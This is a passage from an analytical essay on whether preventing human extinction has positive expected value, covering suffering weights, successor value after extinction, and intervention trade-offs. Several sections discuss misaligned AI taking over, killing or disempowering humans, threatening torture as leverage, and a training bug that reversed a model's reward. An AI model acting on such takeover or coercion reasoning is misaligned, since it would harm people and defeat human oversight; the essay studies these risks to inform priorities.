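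Good futures can be extreme too, and a civilisation that filled galaxies with happy minds would raise the average value of surviving futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that this effect is larger than that of extreme suffering, because many people want great happiness and very few want great suffering. But a cruel ruler who never dies, or a war in which both sides carry out their threats, could contribute much of the expected suffering even if it is very unlikely.

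### Anthis's list of considerations

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to animals and digital minds. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), he says optimists have relied on too few arguments. He lists six considerations that favour a positive future, six that favour a negative one and eleven that could go either way.

Many reasons for optimism about surviving futures have a matching reason for pessimism. People have reduced violence, disease and poverty, but have also done immense harm to each other and to animals. Natural selection can favour altruism, but it can also favour genes that spread at the expense of the animal carrying them. Beings that can suffer might usually be able to protect themselves, or they might be small, strange and powerless.

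The same evidence can even support both sides. If people didn't intend the suffering on factory farms, that supports the view that they generally mean well. But they could end this suffering and choose not to, which can also support the view that their choices cause harm. Anthis tries to avoid counting such evidence twice by dividing it between the categories.

Material progress may also matter less than it seems. Anthis cites US survey data in which happiness has hardly changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. He adds that people might get better at turning wealth into happiness, and that constant happiness could still be well above zero. Progress so far has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, so it is weaker evidence about how minds unlike ours would fare.

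One of his open questions is where to put zero, the point above which a life is worth living. An enormous population with slightly pleasant, slightly boring lives could count as a vast good or a vast harm, depending on a small difference in where that point lies.

Anthis scored the considerations himself and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. These percentages describe how the total varies with his method, so they don't mean there is a 70 per cent chance of a bad future. He warns readers to treat all such estimates with great caution. He concludes, more modestly, that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive, and that improving the quality of the future therefore deserves more resources.

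He also guesses that more than 90 per cent of the long-term-focused effective altruists he raised the question with had never considered it. If so, the popularity of work on extinction risk is not strong evidence that people have weighed these arguments and concluded that the future will be good.

### Survival and flourishing in MacAskill's essays

A more recent series, which MacAskill introduced in 2025, also makes a case for looking beyond survival, but its main concern is that a surviving civilisation will miss out on nearly all the value it could have had. MacAskill argues that work on flourishing is roughly as important as work on survival. He thinks the problem of flourishing is larger and more neglected, but probably harder to make progress on.

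The essay *No easy eutopia* shows how demanding this standard is. If the view in its title is correct, many futures that seem wonderful are worse than a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a near-best future is 100, those futures would be worth less than 60.

One model in the essay treats the future's value as the product of several factors, each above zero and at most one. It explains how a future could lose most of its value without anything going very wrong, since ten factors at 0.8 leave only about 11 per cent of the value it could have had. But a product of positive numbers can't be negative, so the model can't represent a future worse than extinction. The series' formula for survival and flourishing has a similar gap, since it assumes that the average surviving future is good.

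For people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, disappointing good futures lower the share of bad futures at which survival breaks even. That share falls to 9 per cent if good futures contain only a tenth as much happiness as bad futures contain suffering. An essay series about missed opportunities therefore gives these people a reason to worry that survival has negative expected value, as long as very bad futures are a real possibility.

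MacAskill's *Better Futures* covers practical topics including AI rights and the governance of space. Work on either could make mass suffering less likely as well as make good futures better.

### Comparing the numbers with the break-even shares

The figures people have published are difficult to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
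| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | 40 to 1 | Resources spent on things we would value, against things we would find bad in themselves | Wild guess |
| *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* | 1 to 40 | Near-ideal space colonisation, against colonisation with far less happiness | Personal estimate |
| Anthis | 30, 40 and 30 per cent | How often the total is highly negative, weakly negative or weakly positive under different methods | Personal scores |

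None of these figures is an estimate of q, but the first can help show whether survival is good or bad on balance. If happiness and suffering take the same resources to produce, and deliberate effort produces most of both, a ratio of 40 to 1 makes survival good at any suffering weight below 40, and a ratio of 10 to 1 makes it good at any weight below 10. The disagreement over the ratio therefore changes the answer only for people with weights between 10 and 40.

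Gloor's figure is compatible with a small share of bad futures, though it sounds much more pessimistic, because he expects few of the disappointing futures to be hellish. If the 2.4 per cent of space-colonisation futures that are near-ideal are worth 100 each, survival is good on average as long as the rest average more than about −2.5.

His own reasoning suggested a ratio of about 1 to 100, but he adjusted it because other people are more optimistic. He says that, given space colonisation, he might raise the chance of some kind of utopia to as much as 10 per cent after developments such as many countries banning factory farming, a major agreement on AI, or strict rules against needlessly creating sentient software.

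The break-even shares of 50, 9 and 1 per cent apply only if a bad future contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness. Otherwise, they change a great deal.

| Suffering in a bad future, compared with happiness in a good one | q* at w = 1 | q* at w = 10 | q* at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as much | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| The same amount | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Ten times as much | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

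The evidence somewhat favours survival over extinction. For extinction to be better, more than 50 per cent of surviving futures would have to be as bad as the good ones are good. That is unlikely given people's probable intentions, but accidental suffering or a few extreme futures could overturn this judgement.

A break-even share of 9 per cent is much harder to assess. It requires telling a bad share of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent, and none of the arguments is nearly that precise. Both figures seem possible, 15 per cent given the history of factory farming and 5 per cent given how few people want to cause suffering.

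With a break-even share of 1 per cent, survival is good only if someone can be more than 99 per cent confident that a surviving future won't be bad. The record of a civilisation that built factory farms within the last century doesn't justify that much confidence. The best argument for survival at this weight is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that accidental suffering in a bad future would be much smaller than the happiness in a good one. If it is only a hundredth as large, the break-even share returns to 50 per cent.

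## Why extinction caused by AI differs from other extinction

If an engineered virus killed every human, Earth would keep most of its animals and plants but lose the only species able to settle other planets. If an AI system killed every human and could run mines, factories and power stations without them, it could settle those planets itself. A forecast of extinction covers both cases, so it leaves out a second variable, the successor value (a), the value or disvalue of what AI systems or other beings do after humans are gone. The model has so far set a to zero.

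### Adding the successor to the formula

Preventing extinction does good in expectation when survival is worth more on average than whatever would replace it:

(1 − q)g − qws > a

g − a > q(g + ws)

q < (g − a)/(g + ws).

The break-even share, q*, is therefore (g − a)/(g + ws). Suppose g and s are both 1 and the suffering weight, w, is 10. If extinction leaves nothing that feels, q* is 1/11, or 9 per cent, as before. If it leaves a successor worth −1, q* doubles to 2/11, or 18 per cent.

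If someone with this weight thinks 12 per cent of surviving futures are bad, survival is worth 0.88 − 1.2 = −0.32 on average. That is worse than the empty future a fatal pandemic would leave, but better than the successor an AI takeover would leave. On long-run value alone, this person would therefore count preventing the takeover as good and preventing the pandemic as bad. A single figure for extinction would combine the two risks and hide this difference.

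The successor value also depends on w, because a successor's suffering should get the same weight as anyone else's. In the next table, good and bad successors have the same values as good and bad human futures, and any remaining probability goes to a successor that feels nothing.

| What follows extinction | q* at w = 1 | q* at w = 10 | q* at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that feels | 50% | 9% | 1% |
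| 10% chance of a bad successor | 55% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% chance of a good successor | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% chance of a good one, 10% chance of a bad one | 30% | 14% | 10% |

In the second row, q* approaches 10 per cent rather than zero as w grows. For someone who cares only about suffering, preventing extinction by AI is good if humans are less likely than the AI to fill the future with suffering, so even a strict negative utilitarian can want humans to stay in control.

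A good successor has the opposite effect. If AI systems built a civilisation of happy minds, human extinction would be a catastrophe for the people who died but wouldn't end everything of value. With a at 0.5 and w at 10, survival is worse in expectation than the successor once more than about 5 per cent of surviving futures are bad. If a equals g, no surviving future is better than the successor, and q* is zero. But the formula measures only long-run value, so it leaves out the deaths of eight billion people and any right they have to live, which most people would count as reasons against a takeover whatever came next.

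### Takeover without extinction

AI might also displace humans without killing them all. MacAskill argued that this is the more likely outcome in May 2026, in comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He thinks the human species continues in most futures where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI settles space in "essentially all" of them. He put the probability that humans still exist after 2100 if AI disempowers them at above 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more.

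MacAskill's main reason is that keeping humans alive would take few resources. Current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. An AI that wants power doesn't have to kill everybody to get it. Some humans would survive if even a few AI systems cared slightly about keeping them around. The systems might do so out of nostalgia, to honour a promise made to human allies, or to experiment on humans, so the survivors' lives could be anything from comfortable to horrific, though MacAskill expects that most people would feel fine about how they lost control.

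Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in more detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research. He calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems (systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) take over, about 50 per cent of living people die in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Takeover means that the systems seize effectively all power, which excludes gaining it through deals with humans that the systems largely honour. Extinction means that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if an AI rewires them into a very different person without their consent, but not if they agree to become a digital copy.

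Most of the extinction risk Greenblatt estimates comes from industrial expansion. An AI that expands as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, which would kill everyone unless something motivated it to protect them. Protecting them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to do this, either because it cares a little or because another powerful agent would reward it. But a small motivation might not be enough if the AI is impatient, if rival AI systems are racing each other, or if nobody acts on such a minor priority. He estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion. The other ten percentage points come from killings that help the AI seize or keep power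 and from AI systems that want to harm people.

Other people think extinction is close to certain. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone than to keep anyone alive, because it would consume the Earth for resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for sentient life would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth.

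Greenblatt also thinks that an all-powerful AI with no motivation to keep humans alive would kill them all, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely that motivation is. One reader of his notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. By Greenblatt's reasoning, the probability of extinction would then be at least 85 per cent. Nobody has observed a system powerful enough to test either number.

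In March 2025, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated that without a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligent AI, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a misaligned system will wipe out the biosphere this century. He gave this estimate in a written debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). The estimate isn't conditional on an AI takeover, so it includes his view of how likely a takeover is.

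| Source | Estimate | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson | Above 50%, perhaps 80% or more, that the human species continues | AI disempowers humanity | Until after 2100 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | About 25% for extinction | Misaligned AI seizes effectively all power | 300 years from the takeover |
| If Anyone Builds It | Extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival | People rush to build smarter-than-human AI | None given |
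| Colbourn, in Tremlett's debate | About 90% that AI wipes out the biosphere | No enforced moratorium | This century |

MacAskill's and Greenblatt's figures are compatible, but MacAskill's condition is broader. It seems to include a gradual handover that people accept, while Greenblatt's excludes a takeover that happens through fair trade.

The average death toll can mislead in the same way as a merged probability. Linch, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, finds a death rate of around 35 per cent implausible when he thinks through how a takeover would work. He expects either fewer than 5 per cent of people to die or more than 95 per cent. If he is right, Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average of two very different outcomes, neither of which is close to 50 per cent.

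However, which of these people is right about extinction may not matter much for the long-run future. If humans die out in 25 of every 100 takeovers, as Greenblatt supposes, they survive in the other 75. If MacAskill is also right, AI settles space in nearly all 100, and what it does there determines almost all of the value or disvalue. Similarly, Greenblatt doesn't think raising the probability of extinction given takeover from 10 to 90 per cent should change most people's priorities today, because humans lose control either way.

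This supports Grace's decision to combine extinction with disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys, since a question about extinction alone would count only 25 of the 100 takeovers. But neither wording shows what the AI would do once it had control.

### How a misaligned AI could create suffering

An AI with no interest in suffering could still cause it as a side effect. For example, a system that runs an economy across many stars might divide the work among huge numbers of smaller programs, some of which learn from something like pain. If those programs can feel, they would suffer for as long as the economy needs them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that human designers would show a little concern for digital workers, but an indifferent AI would remove the suffering only if doing so made the programs work better.

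This depends on whether software can feel, and the people in Tremlett's debate disagree about how likely that is. Colbourn thinks our AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. David Manheim thinks the most likely default is a takeover by AI that isn't sentient, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience. A common reply is that evolution may have produced consciousness more than once. Octopuses seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either that worm was already conscious or consciousness arose separately in the two lineages, and both possibilities suggest that it isn't hard to produce. But octopuses and vertebrates both have nerve cells, so the comparison is weaker evidence about computers.

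Simulations are a second possible source. An AI might model human history to understand where it came from, or model other intelligent species to predict what it will meet in space. If a simulation copied minds in enough detail, the simulated people might feel what happens to them. This is more speculative than the first source because it requires both digital sentience and a reason to run detailed simulations on a vast scale, when a rough model might answer the same question with less computation. An AI might also stop once it had learned what it wanted to know. Greenblatt's estimates leave out simulated humans, so they don't cover this possibility.

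A misaligned AI could also want something to do with people because humans feature so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks such leftover goals could produce futures that are somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than a future that something had optimised for suffering. He also doubts that an AI would keep such a specific goal after thinking it over. (An AI that learns human values almost correctly poses a separate danger.)

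The third route is conflict. An AI could threaten to torture people, or minds like them, to get something from another agent that cares about them. Greenblatt mentions threats as one way living humans could suffer a fate worse than death. For a threat to end in suffering, the AI must meet or expect to meet such an agent, the agent must refuse to give in, and the AI must then carry out the threat even though doing so no longer gains it anything. Each of these steps may be unlikely. In Greenblatt's notes, all motives for deliberately harming humans, including threats, add perhaps an 8 per cent chance of mass deaths given a takeover. That estimate covers people alive at the time, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one for minds an AI might create later.

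Threats are probably the least likely of these routes, but they could cause the most intense suffering, because the suffering would be intended. Suffering produced as a by-product could still add up to more in total if it continued in every factory for billions of years. For someone with a high suffering weight, a 1 per cent chance that a successor is as bad as a bad human future matters, since at w = 100 it doubles q* from 1 to 2 per cent.

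### Re-evolved life and aliens

Something might replace humans after other kinds of extinction as well. According to an article in Scientific American, a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors because there are too many people in too many places for it to kill everyone. An engineered pandemic is therefore a better example of extinction without a successor. Even then, MacAskill thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth remains habitable. For this reason, and because he thinks AI would settle space after a takeover, he puts the chance at less than 1 per cent that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. In Tremlett's debate fourteen months earlier, he had put the chance of a "point of no return" for intelligent life this century at 1 to 5 per cent.

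Mogensen disagreed with him in that debate. Human technology depends on people building up knowledge over many generations, and Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that evolution wouldn't produce this ability again. He suggests that an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end. Another commenter asked whether MacAskill's later figure accounts for mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Natural defences might fail to recognise these microbes, which could kill many other species as well as humans.

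Wild animals would also survive a pandemic that killed all humans, and would live on for up to a billion years. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Matthew Rendall points out that if most wild animals have bad lives, which he is far from confident about, the worst extinction could be one that kills only humans. A misaligned AI might end the animals' suffering by killing them too, while after a pandemic their suffering would continue without the one species that might relieve it. The future would then have negative value after a pandemic and zero value after an AI that feels nothing killed all life, which is the reverse of the usual worry. But the animals' suffering is limited to one planet, so even a small chance that an AI spreads suffering to other star systems could outweigh it.

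Aliens are the last candidate. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) notes that humans seem to have appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe. One explanation is that expanding civilisations fill space early on, so any species that appears while the universe still looks empty, as ours has, must appear before that happens. The economist Robin Hanson concludes in *What Is At Stake?*, on Overcoming Bias, that such aliens will control all of space within a billion years, so the future of value doesn't rest entirely with us.

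A calculation using the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* gives a best guess that, if humans didn't settle space, alien civilisations would settle 84 per cent of the resources a human civilisation would have reached. More conservative assumptions give 64 per cent. Both estimates rest on the assumption that when someone makes a decision, exact copies of that person elsewhere in a very large universe make it too. There are more copies if civilisations are common, so the calculation gives crowded universes more weight than an ordinary forecast would. For someone who counts only the direct effects of their own choices, the share is much smaller.

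If aliens would use the resources about as well as humans, a share of 84 per cent means that preventing a pandemic that kills everyone adds only 16 per cent of the expected value of a human civilisation. Prevention is still beneficial if that value is positive and harmful if it is negative, so the break-even share at w = 10 stays at 9 per cent.

An AI that takes over and settles space could keep aliens out. If it creates nothing of value, all of the value is lost, compared with 16 per cent in the pandemic, so preventing the takeover is worth about six times as much as preventing the pandemic. If aliens would replace only 64 per cent of the value after the pandemic, preventing the takeover is worth nearly three times as much. Someone who expects most civilisations to be bad would draw the opposite conclusion, since an AI that felt nothing would also keep out the suffering that aliens might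 bring. This all assumes that alien civilisations resemble ours in value, a guess supported only by the idea that we are probably typical.

### What one extinction figure contains

Voters in a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum used "extinction" to mean different outcomes. The question was whether it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" or to improve futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, a phrase that *Beyond Existential Risk* also uses in its definition of existential risk. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter objected that under that definition, a takeover that killed all humans wouldn't count as extinction as long as the AI continued to exist, and so ignored the footnote. Another followed it and treated most work on AI risk as improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. Two people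 with the same beliefs and values could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

The organisers considered counting a world of conscious AI as survival and a world of unconscious AI as extinction. Someone replied that voters would then disagree about the definition itself, for example if only a small part of an otherwise unconscious system had any moral value. Defining extinction by what happens to humans, and asking separately about the successor, avoids this problem.

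| What happens | Human extinction? | What fills the future |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing replaces them | Yes | Wild animals, while Earth stays habitable |
| A pandemic kills everyone and another species or aliens settle space | Yes | A civilisation with unknown values |
| AI kills everyone and feels nothing | Yes | Machines without experience |
| AI kills everyone and creates minds that suffer | Yes | Suffering, perhaps on a vast scale |
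| AI kills everyone and its minds live well | Yes | Happiness, perhaps on a vast scale |
| AI takes over but keeps some humans alive | No | Any of the last three, plus a small human population |

The last row also creates a problem for the bad share, which covers every future in which humans survive, whoever is in control. Suppose humans keep control in 80 per cent of futures and 5 per cent of those are bad. AI takes over in the other 20 per cent, killing everyone in a quarter of them, and 40 per cent of AI-run futures are bad. Humans then survive in 95 per cent of all futures, and 10.5 per cent of these are bad. At w = 10, this is above the 9 per cent at which survival becomes worse than an empty future, so someone who used the figure might conclude that preventing a takeover does harm. But AI controls more than half of the bad futures counted in that figure. A survey could avoid this mistake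 by asking separately how likely a future of suffering is if humans keep control and if AI takes over, whether or not any humans survive.

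## Interventions that lower extinction risk but may worsen survival

A vaccine stockpile, a world government and a safer AI system could each prevent human extinction, but they would leave the survivors in very different worlds. Comparing them requires both d, the fall in the probability of extinction, and x, the rise in the share of bad futures among those in which humans survive. If x is negative, the intervention also improves the futures in which humans survive.

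The table classifies nine interventions by the likely direction of each effect. "Moderate" evidence means the mechanism is fairly well understood, even if the size of the effect is not. "Weak" evidence means a plausible argument and little else. Nobody has measured an effect on the bad share for any of the nine.

| Intervention | Probability of extinction | Evidence | Bad share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
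| AI alignment without special precautions | Falls | Moderate | Could go either way | Weak |
| AI alignment designed to avoid the worst outcomes | Falls | Moderate | Probably falls | Weak |
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Falls | Moderate | Probably falls a little | Weak |
| Refuges and emergency food | Falls | Moderate | May rise | Weak |
| Worldwide surveillance or concentrated power | Falls if small groups are the main threat | Weak | Probably rises | Moderate |
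| Slowing AI development | Probably falls | Weak | Probably falls if developers use the time well | Weak |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | May fall | Weak | Falls | Weak |
| Restraining malevolent leaders | May fall | Weak | Falls | Moderate |
| Protecting digital minds | Hardly changes | Weak | Probably falls | Weak |

### How a near miss happens

AI alignment is the attempt to give AI systems goals that match what people want. If it succeeds, it prevents an AI takeover, whether or not the takeover would have killed everyone. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik worries that an attempt that almost succeeds, which he calls a near miss, could turn out worse than no attempt at all.

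Most possible goals have nothing to do with people. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible does not value sentient beings for their own sake, so it may create few of them, and only as a by-product. As researchers bring an AI's goals closer to human values, it becomes more likely to want sentient beings to exist, because humans value living things, company and experience. If it is slightly wrong about what makes a life good, every life it creates may be flawed in the same way, and nobody can correct the mistake if the AI is more powerful than anyone who objects.

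In Tomasik's first example, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with something like severe depression or anxiety. In his second, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it makes the world as bad as possible by human standards. Tomasik hopes the second example is unrealistic and uses it mainly to explain the idea. The reversed sign would cause far more suffering than the first error, because the AI would be aiming at suffering instead of causing it by mistake.

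He also gives an example from politics. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning in the chairman's inbox was real. The staff member who replied called it "a legitimate email" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply would have kept the hackers out and gibberish would have done no harm, but a reply that was almost right helped them.

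The error can also be in the creators' judgement. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor includes AI systems that do exactly what their creators want, if the creators are cruel or have thought too little about ethics. For example, people might define suffering in a way that leaves out simple digital minds resembling insects. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but an AI with human tastes is more likely to create them, perhaps in simulated nature reserves that people find beautiful or as characters in elaborate games.

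In *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) use Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" for one of three ways they think a superintelligent AI could cause mass suffering. The other two are sentient worker programs and sentient simulations. Even these can occur when programmers partly succeed. An AI taught to care only about humans may treat them well but be indifferent to the suffering of its own worker programs.

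A near miss in alignment can happen even if humans go extinct. If an AI kills everyone and then fills space with its own defective version of happy minds, their suffering counts toward the successor value (the value of what follows human extinction) rather than the bad share (the proportion of survival outcomes that are bad). Whether or not humans survive, the suffering counts against the alignment work that made it possible.

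### Whether more alignment research means more near misses

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, in which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0 and 100 per cent and peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, near misses are very unlikely because nobody has aimed the AI at human values. With perfect research, they don't happen either. More research therefore raises the risk up to some point and lowers it after that, and nobody knows which side of that point we are on.

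Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show why someone focused on suffering might give near misses so much weight. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create if it tried. An AI that cares about suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if an error reverses its goals, it will create the full amount. For someone who counts only suffering, giving the AI this concern does harm in expectation if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether giving an AI this concern is harmful overall.

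The symmetric view gives a very different result, because an AI with the right goals would also create enormous happiness. If the best outcome is as good as the reversed outcome is bad, a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome far outweighs a 1 per cent chance of the reversed outcome.

The curve also covers only near misses, and Tomasik doesn't think it is obvious that they cause more suffering than other AI outcomes. An AI that has learned most human values may avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas an indifferent one would simulate them if that were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create less of it than a fully aligned AI would. But he thinks outcomes close to the reverse of human values could be so terrible that near misses would be the greater danger even if such outcomes were very unlikely.

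### A reversed reward at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind happened in a real training run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI used human ratings to train language models on tasks such as continuing a passage in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to write what people would rate worst.

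The bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, a term that stops a model from drifting too far from natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but with both reversed, training pushed the model toward low ratings while keeping its language natural. Because the researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished.

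As in Tomasik's example, the model could find the worst outcome because people had marked it clearly, and could produce it competently because the rest of the system still worked. But the model produced offensive text, not suffering minds, and a team can fix such a bug and train again. The case shows that one coding error can reverse a goal without anybody noticing for a while. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a system with more safeguards, or whether a powerful AI with reversed goals could make anything suffer.

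### Why Gloor still favours alignment

Gloor thinks alignment is probably good even for people whose main concern is reducing suffering. His main reason is that success would prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause as a by-product. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations and use worker programs, but it would accept slightly cruder simulations or slightly less efficient workers to avoid causing pain.

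He also expects most failed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as making no attempt and getting an AI with random goals. But he worries about near misses, the worst of which may contain more suffering than the average suffering risk. For example, an AI trying to create as many happy minds as possible could create the maximum number of minds in conditions that don't make them happy. Even a fully successful alignment project could provoke threats, because a rival could blackmail an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt them, but would gain nothing by making the same threat to an AI that cared only about paperclips.

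Overall, Gloor judges alignment work to be "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for suffering-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they pay close attention. This rests on his sense of how common the different errors are, which nobody can check yet. If failure leads to a terrible near miss more often than he thinks, alignment work done with little attention to the worst outcomes could easily be negative for these views.

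Based on this distinction, he advises making early AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, so that everyone has longer to find mistakes. Another option is a system that works out what a human overseer would decide after thinking about a question for a very long time, instead of relying on quick feedback. He also likes the idea of first building an AI with limited effects on the world, which could help prevent arms races without anyone having to define human values.

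### Goals that are far from the worst outcomes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the more specific proposal that designers should keep an AI's goals so far from the outcomes of "hyperexistential risks" that no simple error could lead to one. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

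Suppose V is a complete description of human values. A single sign error could turn an AI that maximises V into one that maximises −V. Blackmailers could also use V to work out the worst thing anyone could threaten to do.

Designers could try to guard against an error that reverses the AI's goals by adding a decoy term, W, which makes the worst possible event the existence of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. An AI with reversed goals would then cover the universe with harmless pieces of paper. But Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI would remove W from the goals of any successor it built, because nobody would have any reason to make those papers if the AI didn't object to them. Designers might prevent this by choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway and making the AI object to it only mildly.

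His preferred solution is to build early systems without a complete description of human values. They would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that their operators hadn't approved. Reversing such a system's goals could still kill everyone, but it wouldn't direct the AI towards torment, because those goals would contain no description of torment.

He doesn't think AI designs can be kept as far from ordinary catastrophes as from mass torment, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. Mass torment is easier to avoid because it covers a much narrower range of outcomes. Gloor's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) makes a similar point, that avoiding one set of outcomes is easier than achieving a single very specific one.

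Yudkowsky recommends a kind of merging for AIs that learn from examples labelled by people. He suggests that the labellers put the same "bad" label on death and on fates worse than death. This would hide information that an AI whose goals were reversed could use, whereas a merged category in a survey hides information that funders need.

This protection has drawbacks. One reader of the proposal observed that the AI would have no preference between an empty future and one full of torment. Another found it hard to see how a system could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. The protection is also in tension with Gloor's main reason for supporting alignment, because an AI that doesn't know what suffering is can't take care to spare its own worker programs from it. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem only while the AI has few side effects of any kind.

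### Alignment in numbers

The formula for x*, the largest harmless rise in the bad share, shows how many near misses an alignment programme could cause and still do more good than harm. It is

x* = d(q* − q)/(1 − e + d).

Suppose the programme lowers the probability of extinction, e, from 10 to 9 per cent, the bad share, q, is 2 per cent, and good and bad futures are equally large. The break-even share, q*, is higher if a misaligned AI might leave a bad successor, as in the comparison of AI with pandemics. At w = 10, a 10 per cent chance of one raises q* from 9.1 to 18.2 per cent, so x* is 0.01 × (0.182 − 0.02)/0.91, or about 0.18 percentage points.

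| Suffering weight (w) | x* if misaligned AI leaves nothing that feels | x* with a 10% chance of a bad successor | The same, if near misses contain 100 times as much suffering as other bad futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 points | 0.58 points | 0.012 points |
| 10 | 0.08 points | 0.18 points | 0.002 points |
| 100 | −0.01 points | 0.10 points | 0.001 points |

The second column of results supports Gloor's view that preventing by-product suffering matters. Someone with a suffering weight of 100 could accept a rise of a tenth of a point in near misses if the programme also prevented by-product suffering, but would otherwise see the programme as harmful even if it caused no near misses.

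The last column supports Tomasik's worry. Each near miss in that column reduces value by g + 100ws instead of g + ws, so at w = 10 the programme does net harm if it turns more than about one surviving future in 50,000 into a near miss. We cannot use any argument about AI to tell whether the rate is one in 50,000 or one in 5,000.

Apart from w, every input is a guess. Nobody has measured how much a given piece of research lowers the probability of extinction, how often it would lead to a near miss, how much suffering a near miss would contain, or how often an indifferent AI would create minds that suffer. Researchers could study how often training errors reverse or distort a model's goals. That would help estimate the probability of a near miss but not its severity, which also depends on whether digital minds can suffer.

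### Pandemics and refuges

Biosecurity seems simpler, because it doesn't involve building an AI that might get human values wrong. Daniel assumed, as a first approximation, that preventing pandemics and building shelters don't change the course of a surviving civilisation, so x is about zero. Gloor and Rozendal think x could differ from zero, because a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone still changes what comes afterwards.

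Gloor guesses that a major biological or nuclear catastrophe has about an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space colonisation, because survivors would probably rebuild. He infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. That seems right only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent, preventing it would raise the chance of colonisation by 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

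He then asks whether a rebuilt civilisation would be better or worse than ours. He leans towards worse, since survivors might have harsher values or more hostile politics, but he isn't confident. For example, a shortage of fossil fuels could make technology develop more slowly the second time and spread power more evenly, and it isn't clear whether that would make an AI arms race more or less likely. He tentatively concludes that, on suffering-focused views, the benefits of preventing the catastrophe don't make up for the added risk from colonisation.

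Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), is more optimistic about prevention. It divides the effects of a catastrophe into extinction, collapse followed by recovery, and global disruption without collapse, all of which are avoided if the catastrophe is prevented. Rozendal finds no good reason to think a rebuilt civilisation would be much better or worse than ours, but expects disruption to do lasting damage. Disruption could reverse social progress, start wars, bring authoritarian governments to power, or leave states unable to regulate dangerous technology. If there are more ways for the world to get worse than better, a random shock will probably make it worse.

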